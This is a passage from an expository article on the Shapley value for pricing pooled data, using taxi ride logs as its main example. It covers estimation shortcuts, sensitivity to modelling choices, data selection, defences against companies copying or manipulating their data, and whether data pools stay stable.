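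An estimate from a small sample of joining orders can be far off. In the worked example, where A drives by day, B by night and C round the clock, C adds anything from 0.01 to 0.90, depending on when it joins. An estimate of C's share from three random orders would typically be wrong by about 0.21, nearly half the true value of 0.442.

Structured sampling reduces this error by making every company join equally often in each position. It uses a Latin square, a grid in which every company appears once in each row and once in each column. Each row is a joining order. With three companies, the six possible orders form two Latin squares:

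| Orders sampled | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | 0.230 | 0.293 | 0.437 |
| ACB, BAC, CBA | 0.403 | 0.110 | 0.447 |
| All six (exact) | 0.317 | 0.202 | 0.442 |

Either square gives almost the correct share for C, because C's contribution depends mainly on its position in the joining order. The estimates for A and B are off by almost 0.09, because what each adds when it joins second depends on who joined first. A adds 0.55 when it joins after B but only 0.03 when it joins after C.

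Azcoitia and colleagues tested the shortcuts on 16 companies, for which they knew the exact shares. They ran each method 50 times, for the whole city and for one medium-sized district. Structured sampling was the most accurate in both, with a larger lead for the whole city, where the first company to join brings almost all the value. Its average error was about 10% with on the order of n² training runs, and 4% with on the order of n³. For 16 companies, n² is 256 and n³ is 4,096, but the actual numbers of runs could be multiples of these.

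The researchers considered a 10% error good enough for dividing money. On C's $46,000, that would be $4,600, which might matter to C.

Truncation saves more time by stopping work on an order once the pool's accuracy reaches a set fraction of the full pool's, and giving every later company zero for that order. In the taxi tests, stopping at 95% cut computing time 16-fold and doubled the percentage error. Sampling more orders doesn't remove this extra error, because truncation always ignores the companies that join late. It also misses harm from those companies, such as the two largest in Chicago's district 15, which slightly lowered accuracy when they joined last.

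The researchers needed both shortcuts to value individual drivers. They sampled eight orders per driver, 39,744 in all, which would have required nearly 200 million models without truncation. About seven random drivers were enough to come close to the full pool's accuracy, so the researchers probably stopped evaluating most orders around that point. In that case, each driver's estimate rests on about 56 measured contributions, eight from each of the first seven positions, with the rest set to zero, and is weak evidence for ranking one driver above another.

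### Small shares need small errors

An error that is negligible in a small pool can be larger than the shares in a large one. If 4,968 drivers split an accuracy of 0.98, the average share is about 0.0002. An error of 0.001 is five times that, but it would hardly matter to a company with a share of 0.06.

Tamine and colleagues show that as a pool grows to n contributors, the share of a fixed dataset shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/n, so the error of an estimate has to shrink faster than that. For randomly sampled orders, they can guarantee this only if the number of orders grows faster than n²/(log n)², which is about 33 for 16 contributors and 340,000 for 4,968. These figures indicate only the scale, and the guarantee is cautious. In the researchers' simulation, the error fell faster than the guarantee required because a dataset's contribution to a large pool doesn't vary much.

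Tamine and colleagues also analyse DU-Shapley, a method for valuing whole datasets that Garrido-Lucero and colleagues published in 2024. For each possible coalition size, it replaces the many coalitions of that size with one typical pool, and compares the pool's value with and without a contributor's data. In theory its percentage error falls in proportion to 1/log(n), where n is the number of contributors, so going from 50 contributors to 3,500 only halves it. The simulation was consistent with this rate, but it used invented data and a simple, smooth measure of value. It also compared the estimates with the researchers' own approximate formula, since nobody can calculate exact shares for 3,500 contributors.

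Another approach is to value groups before individuals. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (*From Points to Coalitions*, 2025) sort records into clusters, estimate each cluster's Shapley value, and divide the credit among smaller and smaller clusters. They report that this runs up to 100 times as fast as earlier methods. They designed it for single records, but a taxi platform could value companies first and then divide each company's credit among its drivers. But the method divides credit in proportion to how each part scores alone, so a dataset that is useful only in combination with others, such as a concert calendar, would get nothing from its group.

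### Choices that change the answer

Even an exact calculation depends on choices the companies must make first. One is the baseline, the score that v gives to the empty coalition. The worked example sets it at 0, but a forecast of constant demand might score 0.30 without any logs. The pool then adds only 0.66 to that. Each company joins first in a third of the orders, and its contribution in those orders is now 0.30 smaller, so every share falls by 0.10. That is half of B's share, and the percentages move from 33, 21 and 46 to 33, 15 and 52.

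The table shows this change and two others applied to the same three logs. In the third row, accuracy is measured on a different scale. The original scores are taken to be the fraction of squared error that a forecast removes, and are replaced with the fraction of root-mean-square error removed. Both scales rank all eight coalitions in the same order. In the last row, any forecast from a single company scores zero, on the grounds that one log is too little to train on.

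| Version of v | A's part of $100,000 | B's part | C's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $33,000 | $21,000 | $46,000 |
| Baseline of 0.30 | $32,800 | $15,400 | $51,800 |
| Root-mean-square scale | $35,100 | $19,400 | $45,500 |
| Single companies score 0 | $38,200 | $31,400 | $30,400 |

Under the last rule, C's payment drops from the largest to the smallest. That would be hard to defend here, since C's log alone scores 0.90. The rule would be reasonable in a district where some companies pick up only a few passengers a week, but someone would have to choose the cutoff.

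Diehl and Wilson measured how much such decisions matter for individual records in five public datasets. In a set of credit records, they varied the size below which a coalition counted as having no data, up to a tenth of the set. Changing this threshold could shift the median record's payment by about five times the average payment. The threshold is easy to overlook because software may set it by default. The data-valuation package opendataval, for example, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records unless the user changes the setting.

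Switching to another rule for credit solves only part of the problem. The Banzhaf value gives small coalitions less weight than the Shapley value does, so its rankings barely moved when Diehl and Wilson changed the threshold. But when they changed the accuracy measure, the Banzhaf rankings moved about as much as the Shapley rankings. Leave-one-out ignores small coalitions, and its ranking stays the same on any scale that puts forecasts in the same order, but it divides money badly when logs overlap.

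Changing the accuracy measure can also reverse the order of companies with similar shares. In Chicago's district 11, company 10's share was slightly larger than company 12's under cosine similarity (0.11 against 0.10) but smaller under relative dynamic time warping (0.06 against 0.08).

The companies could compromise by using a weighted average of the two measures. By additivity, the resulting Shapley values are the same weighted average of the two sets of values, so nobody has to train another model. On these rounded figures, company 12 overtakes company 10 once time warping has more than a third of the weight. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and Heymann, 2025) develops a general test of this kind. The method represents each record as a point in space that determines its value under any measure, then calculates how far the results shift as the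 measure changes.

The test period can even change the sign of a contribution. In the earlier example of a market with 80 rides an hour by day and 20 by night, adding a small night company's log lowered the forecast's score from 1.00 to 0.95. If the test fortnight includes a festival that raises night demand to 50 rides an hour, the round-the-clock company's forecast scores 0.95 and adding the night company's log raises the score to 1.00, so the log's contribution changes from −0.05 to +0.05.

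The forecasting model matters in a similar way, because the night company's log can help or harm depending on how the model uses it.

The companies can check several test periods with little extra computation, because they can score the same trained models on each one. Checking another forecasting model means retraining for every coalition. Diehl and Wilson note that researchers often skip such checks, probably because even one Shapley calculation takes a lot of computation. A pool of 16 companies with a fast model can run them, and its members should agree beforehand which version will decide the payments. Otherwise, whoever runs the calculation could pick the version that favours a particular company.

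### Different records, different shares

A company's share also depends on which of its records are used in the calculation. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that sell access to patient records for a model that predicts readmissions. For privacy and licensing reasons, each hospital supplies only a random batch of 500 records per request, so every new batch gives a different model and different shares. Jia and Pei therefore treat a share as a random quantity and estimate its average and variance.

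In one test, they divided 4,898 white wines among ten imaginary sellers by alcohol content. In each round, every seller contributed a random batch of 60 wines to a model that predicted quality. The variances they report imply that a seller's share typically differed from its average by about 0.026. Their value function can't exceed 1, so the ten shares average at most 0.10, and the random choice of wines moved a typical share by at least a quarter of that average. A share computed from a large taxi company's log should vary much less, but some contributors in Chicago had only a few rides in a district.

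Averaging over more batches reduces this variation, but sampling more joining orders doesn't remove it, because it comes from the records themselves. When Jia and Pei increased the number of batches from 10 to 200, the variance of the estimated average share fell by about 94%, which cut the typical error by about three quarters.

A taxi company can't collect last March's records again, but it can resample from the log it has. Jia and Pei tested a similar method, in which each seller supplies one stock of records and the computer repeatedly draws batches from it. With the total capped at 2,500 wines, the estimates of the average share were about 10 to 24 times less variable than with fresh wines for every batch, an approach that the cap limited to four rounds. However, the spread between resampled batches understates the real uncertainty because it leaves out the differences between one stock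 and another. For example, if a company's six weeks of records happen to include a big concert, all its resampled logs come from those same six weeks.

### Old records

Demand changes, so a ride from last week may say more about next week than one from three years ago. Pang, Mi and Chen (2026), in *Temporal-Decay Shapley*, argue that the ordinary Shapley value ignores this, and they multiply each record's marginal contributions by a weight that falls with age:

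w = exp(−λ × age)

The number λ sets how fast the weight falls. When λ is 0.1 per week, a ten-week-old record has a weight of 0.37. A second version lets the decline speed up or slow down with age. A third combines several rates of decline, so that old records with lasting patterns keep some of their value.

The weight w depends only on the record's age, so it is the same for every coalition. The first method therefore multiplies each record's ordinary Shapley value by w. If A's log in the worked example were ten weeks older than the other two, A's share would fall from 0.317 to 0.117. The three shares would then total 0.76 instead of 0.96, and after rescaling, A would receive about $15,300 of the $100,000 instead of $33,000.

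The discount could penalise A twice. If the test period is recent, a company already receives less for a log that no longer matches demand, because the log improves the forecast less. In the example, the discount halves A's payment even though its log is just as useful for the test fortnight as before. The discount is easier to justify when the companies will use the forecast well after the test period, or when they want to reward members for supplying fresh records. Even then, age is a crude guide to usefulness, since last December's rides may predict this December better than October's do.

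Pang and colleagues report that their methods generally beat the usual ones at finding noisy and valuable records, especially in data that change a lot over time. Those tests measure how well a method sorts records, and one that sorts them well can still divide money unfairly.

### Does a high share mark data worth keeping?

A buyer with a limited budget who chooses the companies with the highest Shapley values can get a worse forecast than one who chooses at random. In the first invented city, A and B have interchangeable logs from the centre and Shapley values of 33.2 each, while C covers the outer districts and has a value of 19.7. A buyer who can afford two logs and picks the two highest values gets A and B, whose forecast scores 72. Pairing C with either A or B gives a score of 85, and picking two companies at random would give 80.7 on average.

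Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. Suppose someone knows every contributor's Shapley value but not the value function v, and wants to tell which of two coalitions makes the better forecast. Without further assumptions about v, no method is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, because very different value functions can produce identical Shapley values. A pool of 16 contributors has 65,535 possible coalitions, with one accuracy for each, and the Shapley calculation reduces those accuracies to 16 numbers.

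Their example has three contributors and a test that covers three kinds of data equally. For taxi companies, these could be rides from the centre, the airport and the suburbs. In one city, each company covers a different area, and any two companies score 2/3. In the second city, companies 1 and 2 both cover the centre and the airport, and company 3 covers the suburbs. All three companies have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cities. But in the second city, companies 1 and 2 together score only 2/3, while either of them with company 3 scores 1.

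The proof covers every possible v, including ones that no real forecast would produce. Wang and colleagues also identify cases where choosing by Shapley value works. If some records are clean and others are faulty, and swapping a faulty one for a clean one never hurts, the clean records have the highest values. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since some tested data with deliberate errors and others didn't. Choosing by Shapley value also helps when accuracy is close to a rising function of a sum of fixed scores, one for each record. Overlap between logs breaks that pattern, because a log is worth less to a buyer who already has a similar one.

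Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failure to two problems. A single number doesn't show what a dataset is good at, and adding up the numbers ignores overlap. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each test case. This needs no extra training, because accuracy is an average over test cases and the models are the same. In the second city, the values by area are:

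| Company | Centre | Airport | Suburbs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

NASH then adds up the chosen companies' values within each area and applies a curve that flattens as the total rises, so extra credit counts for less where the forecast is already good. Companies 1 and 2 have totals of 1, 1 and 0 in the three areas, and companies 1 and 3 have 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With the curve 1 − exp(−2x), the first pair scores 1.73 and the second 2.13, so NASH picks companies 1 and 3, the better pair. For larger problems, it adds one item at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most.

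Tian and colleagues tested this on small classification and regression tasks and on fine-tuning language models, including one with seven billion parameters. Choosing the records with the highest Shapley values sometimes did worse than choosing at random. NASH did better than both at every selection size in their main experiments. When they added wrong labels to the data, choosing by Shapley value improved, as Wang and colleagues' theory predicts, but NASH still did better.

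These experiments involved choosing among individual records. A pool of 16 companies that has calculated exact shares has already scored every coalition, so a buyer can look up the best pair. NASH would be more useful to a platform with thousands of drivers, but it would need a measure that is a sum or average over hours or districts, and cosine similarity is neither.

Choosing data is also a sequence of decisions, because each purchase changes the value of the remaining data. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* treats it this way and describes the Shapley value as a short-sighted approximation to the best sequence. After buying A's log, the buyer in the first city should value B's at 2 points and C's at 15, regardless of their Shapley values.

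The Shapley value can still be a reasonable way to divide credit after the forecast exists, but it can be a poor guide to whose data to drop. In the first city, a pool that cut costs by dropping its lowest-paid member would drop C and lose 14 points of accuracy, compared with only one point for dropping A or B.

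## Can a company raise its share by manipulating its data?

The law required Chicago's taxi companies to report their rides, but members of a voluntary pool choose which records to submit, and their payment depends on that choice. Under the Shapley value, a company can often earn more by replication, which means submitting the same data several times under different names.

### Entering the same data twice

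A company can raise its share by copying its data, and *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) gives the standard example. Sellers A and B hold identical data, and either dataset alone makes the forecast as good as both together. Whoever joins first earns all the credit, and each joins first in half of the orders, so each gets half. A then registers a second seller under a false name and gives it a copy of the data. Each of the three sellers now joins first in a third of the orders, and A controls two of them. A's share rises to two thirds and B's falls to one third, though the forecast is no better.

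According to Falconer and colleagues, if A enters K copies of its data alongside the original, its share is (1 + K)/(2 + K), which is 80% with three copies and 91% with nine.

A copy raises a company's share by an even larger proportion in a larger pool. If n companies have identical logs, one copy raises a company's share from 1/n to 2/(n + 1). With 16 companies, the share rises from 6.3% to 11.8%. Chicago's citywide forecast was close to this case, because every company could forecast the city almost as well alone as with the full pool's data.

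The Shapley axioms allow replication because they treat each listed dataset as a separate player, whoever owns it. Symmetry gives the copy the same share as the original. Efficiency fixes the total, so the copy's share comes out of other sellers' shares. The null player axiom doesn't exclude duplicate logs, including this one.

Copying its data also raises a company's share when the companies' logs only partly overlap. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that copying never lowers a contributor's total Shapley value if the pool's value is submodular and a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original. Each copy raises the total by less than the one before, and the total approaches the value of the contributor's data alone. Copies make it more likely that the data join the coalition early, when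 they add most.

In the first invented city, A and B have interchangeable logs from the centre and C covers the outer districts. If A enters copies, the Shapley values change as follows:

| Copies A adds | A's total | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 33.2 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 44.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Very many | 70.0 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

B loses most because its log is the closest substitute for A's.

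Company A could add small random errors to its copies to make them harder to find. Han and colleagues show that if a disguised copy adds at most a small amount ε to any coalition that already holds another copy, A gains at most (k + 1)ε more from k disguised copies than from k exact ones. The disguise therefore adds little to A's gain.

### Discounting similar data

Agarwal and colleagues propose a modified rule, Robust-Shapley, which multiplies each seller's Shapley value by

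exp(−λ × total similarity to the other datasets)

The similarity between two datasets is a number from 0 to 1, such as their cosine similarity, and λ sets the size of the discount. With λ = 1, sellers A and B each receive 1/(2e) of the money, or about 18%. If A adds a copy of its data, its total falls to 2/(3e²), or about 9%, so A no longer gains by copying.

The rule leaves much of the money undistributed. Even when both sellers are honest, 63% of the buyer's payment goes to nobody.

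Agarwal and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable when sellers are anonymous. Suppose the market has three sellers with identical data. They might be three honest companies, or they might be A, B and a copy of A. The market can't tell which, so it must treat both cases alike. Any rule that pays out all the money and treats identical sellers equally gives each name a third, so A gets two thirds in the dishonest case.

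Robust-Shapley also penalises honest companies whose data happen to be similar. Agarwal and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rewards sellers for unique information. But if 16 taxi companies had logs with a similarity of 0.95 to one another, the discount would leave the 16 companies about $5 in total from a $100,000 sale. This calculation uses λ = 0.69, the value in the proof that the rule works.

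### The Banzhaf value and its limits

The Banzhaf value, which counts every coalition equally, also removes the gain from copying. Han and colleagues prove that one copy leaves the copier's total unchanged and that further copies lower it. Under their assumptions, k copies multiply the total by (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is 1 for one copy, 0.75 for two and 0.5 for three.

The table applies the three rules to a $100,000 sale in which A and B hold identical data. Before any copying, A and B receive equal amounts under each rule.

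| Rule | A and B each, before | A, after one copy | B, after A's copy | Unpaid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $50,000 | $66,700 | $33,300 | $0 |
| Robust-Shapley (λ = 1) | $18,400 | $9,000 | $4,500 | $86,500 |
| Banzhaf value | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Under the Banzhaf value, A gains nothing, but B loses half its payment. Under Robust-Shapley, A loses about half its payment and B loses about three quarters. Falconer and colleagues call both rules only weakly robust because a spiteful seller might accept a loss to hurt a competitor.

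The Banzhaf value's protection also depends on not paying out the full $100,000. If the companies scale up the payments to distribute all of it, A receives $66,700 again, as the proof by Agarwal and colleagues implies.

Han and colleagues design another rule, confusingly named the Robust Shapley value, which sharply reduces the weight of small coalitions. In a pool of 16 companies, it cuts the weight on a company's stand-alone forecast from 1/16 to about 1/103,000. Leave-one-out is also robust to copying, but only because a copy makes the original redundant, so both earn nothing.

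### Scoring by intervention

Falconer and colleagues keep the Shapley value and change how the market scores a coalition. Their method is for sellers of variables, such as an airline that sells its passenger counts to a hotel. The market trains one linear model on all the sellers' variables. To score a coalition, it keeps the members' variables and fills in the other sellers' variables with plausible values.

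Scoring by observation fills in the variables a coalition lacks based on the variables it has, while scoring by intervention draws the missing values from those variables' whole history, regardless of the coalition's own data.

Suppose the airline also sells a copy of its counts, with small random errors, under another name. The fitted model does not use the copy, because it would add errors to the forecast but no information. Under observation, a coalition with only the copy still scores well, because the copy gives an almost exact estimate of the missing original. The copy therefore gets as much credit as the original. Under intervention, the copy gives no information about the missing original, so the coalition scores no better than one with no data, and the copy gets no credit.

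The proof uses the fact that a fitted linear regression's errors are uncorrelated with every variable in the model. If the copy had a nonzero weight w, its random errors would enter the forecast, multiplied by w, and no other variable could cancel them. The forecast's errors would then be correlated with the copy's errors, so w must be zero. Because the copy earns nothing and the original's weight is unchanged, nobody's payment changes, and the market still pays out all the money.

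This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which concerns exact copies, because the argument for w = 0 requires the copy to contain some random error. With exact copies, the data don't determine how to split the weight. The kind of model that Falconer and colleagues use would split it equally, which brings back the two-thirds share. A market can easily find exact copies but can't tell whether they come from one owner or two.

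The method can also penalize honest sellers. A seller that measures the same thing as another, but less precisely, may earn nothing because its variable looks like a noisy copy, even if it would have given a good forecast alone. Falconer and colleagues defend paying for what the model uses. Sellers whose missing data would most damage the forecast then have the most reason to keep supplying them.

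### The wind-farm test

Falconer and colleagues tested the method on simulated hourly output from nine wind farms in South Carolina, covering 2007 to 2013. One farm was the buyer, and the task was to forecast its output an hour ahead. The other farms offered their output from the previous hour, which is useful because wind that reaches one farm often reaches its neighbours later. The researchers screened out two farms whose data were redundant with the buyer's, leaving six sellers. Together, the sellers' data reduced the forecast's loss, a measure of its error, by 13.3% on new data.

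One seller then entered four extra copies of its data. Under observation, its revenue rose above every other seller's, and four of the other five earned less than before. Under intervention, the copies earned nothing and the seller's revenue stayed the same. Robust-Shapley paid this seller less with each copy, and much less than the other rules did, because it also penalised natural similarity between neighbouring farms. Under the Banzhaf value, the seller's payment held steady with one copy and fell with more.

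The test shows that the method works in favourable conditions. Seven years of hourly data is a lot for a model with so few variables, and the screening removed two farms with heavily overlapping data.

Falconer and colleagues warn about strongly correlated variables. Intervention can combine values that never occur together, such as a gale at one farm and calm at the farm next door, and the model's accuracy in such cases is unknown. Correlation also makes the model's weights uncertain when the record is short, and payments depend roughly on the square of the weights. If a variable's weight is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, its payment has a typical error of about 40%. If the variable has a correlation of 0.95 with another seller's, the standard error roughly triples, and the typical error is about as large as the average payment. More data reduce this error. Falconer and colleagues mention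 possible remedies for short records, such as scoring only realistic combinations of values, but they didn't test them.

### Noise, missing records and invented ones

A company can also alter the data it submits under its own name, by adding noise to stop rivals from benefiting, withholding records, or inventing some. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Bayesian Regression Markets*, prove that a seller of variables earns the highest expected payment if it adds no noise, because noise makes its variables less useful to the model. This result holds only on the data used to fit the model, and only when there is enough of it. It covers random errors that average zero, but not other kinds of false data.

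A company that knows the test data can edit its records to match. Suppose it records eight rides an hour by day and five by night, and the test period has four times as many rides by day as by night. Deleting three of its night rides per hour would give its log a perfect cosine similarity to the test data. If the test period were unusual, the edited log would earn the company more but make forecasts for later weeks worse.

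In their 2026 work on truthfulness, Sim and colleagues argue that the scoring must therefore depend on something the contributors don't know. In their design, a trusted mediator holds a hidden test set. The contributors agree on a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible outcome. The value of a coalition is the logarithm of the probability its model gives to the hidden data, minus the same figure for a model with no data. The mediator then calculates Shapley values as usual.

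With a logarithmic score, a company gets the best expected score by forecasting the probability it believes. If it believes that a district has a 70% chance of being busy, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of −0.61, compared with −0.76 for a forecast of 90% and −0.69 for 50%. Duplicating records is like forecasting 90%, because it makes the model more confident than the evidence justifies.

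Sim and colleagues prove that if the other contributors are honest, a contributor maximises its expected Shapley value by submitting data that reflect everything it knows. Lying also lowers the liar's expected Shapley value by at least as much as anyone else's, so a contributor can't expect to overtake a rival by lying. These results assume that everyone accepts the model, that the hidden data fit it, and that each contributor submits only one dataset, so they don't cover a contributor that submits copies of its data under false names.

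The researchers tested this with three contributors and four prediction tasks, including predicting heart disease and the output of a power plant. One contributor tried submitting half its data, adding noise to the outcomes, adding noise to the inputs, tripling its records, and inventing records. In every task, it received the highest Shapley value when it submitted its data honestly. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to the test outcomes, the contributor sometimes received a higher value by withholding or corrupting data, because this made the model less confident.

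The guarantee is difficult to combine with a fixed budget. Sim and colleagues can prove it only if the mediator sets the payment per unit of value in advance. If the companies instead divide a $100,000 sale in proportion to their Shapley values, each company's data also affect the payment per unit, and the proof no longer holds. Capping the payments also weakens the guarantee. In one test with a cap, a contributor that tripled its records earned as much as an honest one.

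### Which protections work for pooled ride logs?

A pool of taxi companies can't use scoring by intervention directly, because the method needs a model in which each seller's variable has its own weight, and pooled ride logs all go into the same columns. The companies could instead treat each company's hourly ride count as a separate variable and use those counts to forecast citywide demand. But the counts rise and fall together, and the pool may have only a few weeks of them, and Falconer and colleagues expect trouble under those conditions.

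Companies that pool records can discount similar logs or switch to the Banzhaf value. In Han and colleagues' tests on sellers who pooled records, copying raised the copier's share under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf value.

These rules assume that copies don't change the forecast, but they do if the model adds up everyone's rides, as in the Chicago study. Take the earlier market with 80 rides an hour by day and 20 by night. A round-the-clock company records 8 by day and 2 by night, and a night company records 3 by night. If the night company enters its log twice, the pool's accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.86, and the company's share of the money falls slightly, from 10.2% to 9.7%. But copying can also be profitable while improving the forecast. If the round-the-clock company enters its log twice instead, accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and its share rises from 90% to 94%.

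The hidden test set suits forecasting because future rides are unknown when the companies submit their logs. But a pool without a regulator's figures would have to rely on the companies' own reports of those rides, and a company could shape its report to match its earlier log. For pools with no independent test set, Sim and colleagues suggest scoring each contributor's data only against records set aside from the others. In their tests, this restored the incentive to be honest but made the rewards less fair. Two equally useful contributors can receive different rewards, and a contributor that invents records can lower the others' rewards by corrupting the test data.

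A pool of companies can defend against replication more simply than an anonymous market can, because it can check who its members are. Sim and colleagues suggest using business registrations. But a company could register several brands and divide its taxis among them. Data from a handful of drivers can produce a citywide forecast almost as good as the full pool's, so each brand's log could be nearly as useful as the whole company's. The company would gain almost as much as by copying its data, and there would be no duplicate rides to detect. To prevent this, the pool would have to treat all brands with the same owner as one contributor.

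## Would companies join the pool and stay in it?

A company that can't raise its share by cheating may still stay out of the pool, or leave it with other members. A fair division doesn't prevent this. The Shapley value bases each company's share on what it adds on average, but a group thinking of leaving compares its combined share with what it could earn on its own.

### Stable divisions and the core

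The core is the set of ways to divide the pool's value so that no group of contributors could do better by leaving and pooling among themselves. A division is in the core if the shares add up to v(full pool) and the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S).

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, treats the core as a prediction of which agreements will hold and the Shapley value as a standard of fairness. The core can contain many divisions or none. In his example, any two of three players can win a prize of 1. The core is empty because, however the three divide the prize, some pair receives less than 1 and could do better by leaving.

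Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that his value lies in the core when v is supermodular, meaning that a company's marginal contribution never shrinks as the pool grows. Under this condition, if companies join one at a time and each receives what it adds, each member of a group S receives at least as much as it would if S's members joined alone in the same order. Those smaller amounts sum to v(S), so S's members together receive at least v(S). This holds for every order, and therefore for the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

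The ride log and concert calendar have Shapley values of 0.70 and 0.10, which are higher than their scores alone (0.60 and 0), so neither company would gain by leaving the pool.

### If a buyer pays for accuracy

Pools are much less stable when the companies' logs overlap. In the worked example, A drives by day, B by night and C round the clock. If a buyer pays in proportion to accuracy, C will stay only for a share of at least 0.90, because its log scores 0.90 alone. A and B score 0.95 together, so they will stay only for a combined share of at least 0.95. These add up to 1.85, but the pool earns only 0.96, so no split keeps everyone in and the core is empty. If the full pool's forecast sells for $100,000, C could sell its own for about $93,800, more than twice its Shapley payment of $46,000.

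The core is empty here because the companies' logs overlap. A division in the core can't give a company more than its leave-one-out value, because the other members must receive at least what they could get without it. Overlap makes these values small, and they add up to 0.20, while the companies have 0.96 to divide. The core is also empty in the Chicago district where one company carried 49% of the rides, because the leave-one-out values there add up to less than a twentieth of the pool's value.

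The calculation assumes that C could sell its forecast at full price while A and B were selling a rival one. That is plausible if there are many buyers, but a single buyer could play the two sides off against each other. Suppose we add the buyer as a fourth player, without whom nobody earns anything. The buyer can get 0.95 from A and B alone, so C can't get more than 0.01. It can get 0.90 from C alone, so A and B can't get more than 0.06 between them. The core is no longer empty, but in every division in the core the buyer pays at most about $7,300 for a forecast worth $100,000 to it. Each side is tempted to leave the pool, but all three companies would lose heavily if it broke up.

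Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, recommend the core for paying data suppliers. They cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people divide money in markets better than the Shapley value did. When the core is empty, they use the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. If several divisions tie, they choose the one with the smallest sum of squared shares.

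In the worked example, the least core gives C 0.455 and A and B 0.2525 each, although A's log is better than B's. The largest shortfall is 0.445, compared with 0.458 under the Shapley value, so the least core is barely more stable.

Research on the least core has mostly tested how well it ranks training records, not whether suppliers would stay in the pool. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023) repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments and concluded that the sampled least core is too sensitive to the machine-learning problem to apply easily. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) reports that a newer way of computing it ranked records better than the Shapley value in nearly all comparisons.

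### If the companies use the forecast themselves

Now suppose the companies use the pooled forecast themselves, and any of them can keep its own forecast when that is more accurate. Suppose also that a gain of 0.01 in accuracy is worth the same to every company, and that the companies can pay one another. The value of a group is then its members' total gain in accuracy over their stand-alone forecasts.

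| Group | Gains from pooling | Total gain | Sum of the members' Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 0.45, B 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| A and C | A 0.43, C 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| B and C | B 0.40, C 0 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| All three | A 0.46, B 0.56, C 0.06 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The Shapley value gives A 0.47, B 0.44 and C 0.17. A and B receive 0.91 between them but could gain 1.00 without C, so they would drop C.

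C's share is too large because A and B can largely replace it. C adds 0.46 when it joins A alone and 0.40 when it joins B alone, but only 0.08 when it joins both. The Shapley value credits C partly for what it adds when it joins before A or B, while A and B care only about what it adds when it joins last.

*A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives an exact test for three-member pools in which separate groups are always worth at least as much together as apart. The test adds what a member is worth alone to the average of what it adds to each of the other two. The Shapley value is in the core exactly when, for every member, this sum is at most twice what the member adds when it joins last. For C the sum is 0.43 and the limit is 0.16, so C fails, while A and B pass easily. Dehez and Pacini calculate that if all values are equally likely, 64%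 of such three-player games with a non-empty core pass the test but only 30% are supermodular, so Shapley's condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

Stable divisions do exist in this case. One gives A 0.55, B 0.47 and C 0.06. Another requires no payments, because each company uses the joint forecast and keeps its own gain, which is 0.46 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.06 for C. No group can do better by leaving under this second division, because a smaller pool never gives any of its members a better forecast.

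*Information Sharing Games* proves more generally that when people pool information before making decisions, the gains can always be divided so that nobody's share falls when someone new joins. But the division without payments can look unfair. B gains most because its own forecast was the worst, and C, which has the best log, gains least.

### Which companies would choose a joint model?

In the model-sharing games of Donahue and Kleinberg, nobody pays anybody. Each participant wants the smallest error in predicting its own demand, and joins whichever group gives it that. When all participants have the same amount of data, they agree on whether to pool. When the amounts differ, so do their preferences. In this example, two companies have five records each and a third has 25:

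| Who pools | Error of each small company | Error of the large company |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| The two small companies | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| The large company and one small one | 1.72 (2.00 for the one left out) | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 0.41 |

Plain averaging weights companies by their number of records, so a joint model with the large company mostly reflects that company's customers. The small companies therefore prefer to pool with each other, while the large company would like exactly one small partner. The only stable arrangement is for the small companies to pool and the large one to stay alone.

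Letting each company blend the joint model with its own makes pooling more attractive, but the full pool can still break up. Suppose three small companies have 30 records each and a large one has 300. Working alone, each small company has an error of 0.333 and the large one has an error of 0.0333. In the full pool, with the best blends, these errors fall to 0.280 and 0.0326, so no company would gain by leaving alone. But the three small companies could cut their error to 0.278 by leaving to form their own pool. If each company can instead choose a separate weight for every other company's model, the small companies' error in the full pool falls to 0.269, and they no longer have a reason to leave.

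A gain of 0.002 is enough to break up the pool, but any cost of reorganising would outweigh it. Donahue and Kleinberg leave out such costs, and they assume each company knows how many records it has but not how unusual its customers are.

For a forecast of the whole market, the company with the best log has the least to gain. In Chicago's predictable districts it had almost nothing to gain, so the others would need to offer it something else to join. Universal sharing is "not a foregone conclusion" even among competing transport operators whose services passengers combine in one trip, according to NYU's *Understanding data sharing between mobility providers*, which summarises work by Qi Liu.

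### Rewards in model quality

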